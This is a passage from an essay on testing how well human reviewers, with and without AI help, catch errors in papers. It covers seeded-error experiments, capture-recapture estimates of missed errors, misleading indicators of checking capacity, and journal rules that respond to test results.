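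### Checking with and without AI

The most relevant recent experiment used errors that were already in published papers. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the paper or its code themselves.

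| | Without AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

After adjusting for differences between teams and events, unaided teams found about one more major error than assisted teams (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). On average, teams missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about but had not made public. Assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more of these than unaided teams, but the confidence interval runs from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't help people find errors, and weaker evidence that it made them worse at it. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now long out of date.

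Newer AI systems find many errors by themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. These scores aren't comparable with those of the BMJ's reviewers, who looked for different errors in different papers, but they support the view that machines can take over much of the work of finding errors. So does a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Respondents at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that tried out AI reviews, preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured opinions, though, so it doesn't establish whether the AI or human reviewers missed fewer errors.

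Even a good AI tool can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), AI help generally made people more accurate at finding defects in video games. But when the AI misjudged a case, people with its help were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A test of AI-assisted reviewers therefore needs a separate score for the errors that the AI misses.

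*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a good design for such a test, with 50 students, but has no results yet. Each student first submits a review that they can't change. Half then get AI feedback, while the others continue alone for the same length of time, so that extra time reading the paper under review doesn't explain any difference between the groups.

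### Running a seeded-error test

The institution should begin with the kinds of mistakes that its field really makes, which it can take from published corrections. It might plant errors like these, adapted from recent tests of AI reviewers:

| Type | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Number | The abstract reports a 2.5-fold speed-up, but the results still say 2.25 |
| Overstated claim | A method that did about as well as earlier ones now beats them all |
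| Citation | The paper reverses the conclusion of a study it cites |
| Omission | The paper no longer explains how the researchers calculated the main measure |

The first two examples come from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). The omission comes from Litvak, whose first set of errors was so easy that the AI systems found almost all of them. In the final set, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. A specialist should therefore confirm that each change is an error and that a careful reader could notice it, and a few people should try the test before the institution uses it.

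In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity in papers. They usually planted four in a copy, to keep the number of mistakes realistic. They also gave the AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper, with no planted errors. Without clean copies, a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The original paper may contain real mistakes, so someone has to judge whether each objection to a clean copy is a false alarm.

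Reviewers should agree in advance that some of the papers they receive during the year will be tests with planted errors, without being told which ones. The institution then randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without AI. It also has to supervise the group working without AI, since people often use AI when told not to. Two scorers who don't know which group a reviewer was in decide whether each comment identifies a planted error.

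Institutions should score each type of planted error separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Zubeldia and colleagues' own AI reviewer found 80% of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 47% of the citation errors. Scores on planted errors also may not predict how well people find real mistakes, which can be harder to find. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. A seeded-error test is therefore better for comparing groups or years than for estimating how many real errors people catch.

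The test also has to be large enough to detect a decline. If reviewers found 30% of the errors last year, the institution would need about 290 attempts each year, each by one reviewer to find one error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. With four errors per paper, that is about 73 reviews a year. In practice it would need more, because some reviewers are much better than others. BMJ reviewers in the training trial took just under two hours per paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, so 73 reviews would take roughly 140 hours. Small journals could share a test to reach enough reviews.

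The institution should repeat the test every year with mostly new errors, because people will talk about the old ones. Litvak notes that a set is no longer useful once it is published. But scores will fall if the new errors are harder, even when reviewers are as good as before. Keeping perhaps a quarter of the errors secret and reusing them each year with different reviewers would make scores comparable across years.

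Planted errors must never reach the scientific record. A journal should get permission from the paper's authors, keep the altered copies in a closed system and tell reviewers about the errors after they submit their reports. A database should test its curators on a separate copy of its data, since other databases could import a false label within days. Reviewers should not upload test papers to outside AI tools, which might keep them. The papers should be unpublished or very recent, so that neither a reviewer nor a model can recognise the original. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers posted after the models' training cutoff.

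### Estimating how many errors remain

Two people who check the same paper independently can estimate how many errors they both missed, even if nobody has planted any. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second checker found six of the first checker's 12, or half. If she also found half of all the errors in the paper, her 10 are half of the total, so the total is 20:

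estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so about four remain. With such small numbers, this is only a rough guide. If they had both found five of the same errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven remaining. If they had both found seven, it would be about 17, with two remaining.

The estimate assumes that each checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. This is wrong if both rely on the same AI tool. The examples below all concern a paper with 20 real errors.

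| Checkers | First finds | Second finds | Shared | Estimated to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work independently | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Use the same AI tool | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Have different specialties | 10 | 10 | 2 | 32 | 2 |

In the second row, the tool shows both checkers the same nine errors, and they add only three of their own. The large overlap makes it look as if they have found everything. Giving the checkers different AI tools may not help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that they were worth about two independent votes. It is safer to have both checkers submit a list of errors before either uses AI, and to base the estimate on those lists.

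Even then, the estimate will often be too low, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. If a paper has ten easy errors that each checker finds 90% of the time and ten hard ones that each finds 10% of the time, the formula gives a total of about 12 instead of 20. False alarms raise the estimate, because a mistaken objection adds to one checker's count but not to the overlap. Someone should therefore confirm that the reported errors are real before applying the formula.

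Planting errors in papers can also help estimate how many real errors a checker misses. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in AI papers. People also confirmed 263 real mistakes that the checker found in 60 published papers. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, those papers contain about 438 (263 ÷ 0.6), and it missed about 175. If real mistakes are harder to find than planted ones, it missed more.

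### Other signs of checking capacity

Institutions can collect some other figures more cheaply, but each can give a false impression.

| Indicator | How it can mislead | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a claim to its first independent check | Leaves out claims that nobody ever checks | Share of claims checked within a year |
| Number of people able to referee a topic unaided | Includes people who are out of practice or always decline | Number who recently passed a test and accepted a request |
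| Share of results with a readable derivation | AI can write explanations that nobody has followed | Share that a referee has explained in their own words |
| Share of errors caught by people rather than AI | Falls when AI improves, even if people stay as good | Share of planted errors that people catch |

If people check 20 of a field's 100 claims within a month and ignore the other 80, the average time to a check is under a month. A field could also lower this average by checking its easiest claims first.

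Counting qualified people is especially unreliable. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) studied 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers. Most of the qualifications it examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict how highly editors rated the reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data in which a background in statistics or epidemiology did predict better ratings. It also suggests calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would measure their ability more directly.

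Work logs can show who caught each error when people and AI agents do research together. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a person worked with several agents. Agent errors caught by the person made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The share could be lower in the second experiment because the agents caught more errors, so it doesn't show that the person was less careful. The logs also leave out errors that everyone missed.

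Ding and colleagues point out that an institution can't tell from a log of accept and reject decisions whether people are checking the material carefully or rubber-stamping it. It can find out by occasionally planting an error and seeing whether they catch it.

### Results that should change the rules

The institution should decide how it will respond before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. A journal could adopt rules like these:

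| Result, confirmed by a second test | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers with AI find more errors overall, and no fewer of those the AI misses | Allow AI throughout the review |
| They find more errors overall, but fewer of those the AI misses | Require an unaided review first, then allow AI |
| Unaided reviewers' scores fall by ten points | Pay for regular practice without AI |
| People find almost nothing that AI misses in one type of error | Let software check that type |
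| People and AI both miss most errors of one type | Change what authors must submit |

The last response is probably the most useful, because reviewers are hard to improve. Short training wears off, and the Cochrane review found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods. In one of Litvak's papers, no system flagged the loss of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A journal could require every author to say on the submission form whether they had reported all of these, and software could return any paper that left the answer blank. Authors might still answer falsely, but reviewers would no longer have to notice that the statement was missing.

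Editors may be reluctant to publish poor scores, so a professional society should run the test and publish the results for each type of error. It should keep individual scores private, because most reviewers are volunteers and many would probably refuse to take part if one poor score could damage their reputation.
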